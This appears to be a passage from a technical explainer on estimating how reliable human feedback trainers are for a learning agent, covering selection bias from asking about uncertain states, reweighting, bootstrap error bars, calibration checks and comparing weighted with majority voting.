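An agent that always asks the trainers it rates most reliable will learn little more about the others, so an early error in rating one of them can go uncorrected. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates could also lead a system to ask some groups of people too rarely. Putting some questions to randomly chosen trainers reduces both risks.

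### When the agent asks only about uncertain states

Asking about uncertain states helps the agent learn, as in the experiments by Erskine and colleagues, but it can make trainers look worse than they are. Suppose a trainer is right on 95 per cent of easy states and 60 per cent of hard ones. If 80 per cent of the agent's states are easy, the trainer's average reliability is 88 per cent. But if 90 per cent of the questions are about hard states, the trainer would score only 63.5 per cent, even when graded against a perfect answer key.

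This can also distort comparisons between trainers. A trainer who joined when the agent was asking about every state would seem more reliable than an equally good one who joined later and saw only the difficult states.

The operator can correct the average by recording how likely the agent was to ask about each state and giving more weight to answers about states it rarely chose. With 100 questions, 90 of them about hard states, this would bring the expected score back to 0.88, but with a standard error of 0.056, compared with 0.032 for 100 questions about randomly chosen states. The weighted average is less precise because it relies heavily on the ten answers about easy states. Weighting can't correct for states the agent never asks about.

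A simpler solution is to choose perhaps a fifth of the questions at random and estimate average reliability from those alone. The random questions can also reveal states where the agent is confidently wrong, which it would never choose to ask about. But if the agent will use the advice only in hard states, the lower score is the right one.

### Checks before using an estimate

Every reliability estimate needs an error bar. The operator can get one by drawing a new sample of states from the data, with repeats allowed, refitting the model, and doing this several hundred times. Each state should be drawn with all its answers, because treating repeated answers about one state as independent makes the error bar too narrow. If the error bar includes 0.5, the operator can't tell from the data whether the trainer's advice should count for or against an action. A trainer who gets 28 of 50 known answers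 right has an estimated reliability of 0.56 with a margin of error of 14 percentage points, so giving that trainer no weight is safer for now.

The operator should also refit the model from other starting values, including a set in which every trainer is worse than chance. If the best fits have the same likelihood but different reliabilities, the operator needs an anchor to choose between them.

The operator should keep some known answers out of the fitting and use them to test the model. An operator who also uses them to choose among several fits, as Czempin and colleagues do with their trusted subset, needs a fresh set for the final test. The test should also check the model's probabilities. Of the verdicts the model rates 90 per cent likely to be right, about 90 per cent should be right. If only 75 per cent are, the trainers probably share mistakes, and the agent should give their combined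 verdict less weight.

The last check is whether the estimates improve decisions. On the held-out questions, the weighted vote should do better than both an ordinary majority vote and the best single trainer. Only the questions where two methods disagree can help show which is better. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, only the weighted vote is right on 14 and only the majority vote is right on 6. That is an improvement of 4 percentage points, but two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about 12 per cent of the time.

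The operator should pick the best single trainer using one set of known answers and score that trainer on a different set. If ten trainers all have a reliability of 0.8 and answer 50 questions each, the top score will average about 0.89 through luck. If the weighted vote doesn't beat a simple majority vote on new questions, equal weights are the safer choice. If one trainer reliably beats both votes, the agent should follow that trainer.
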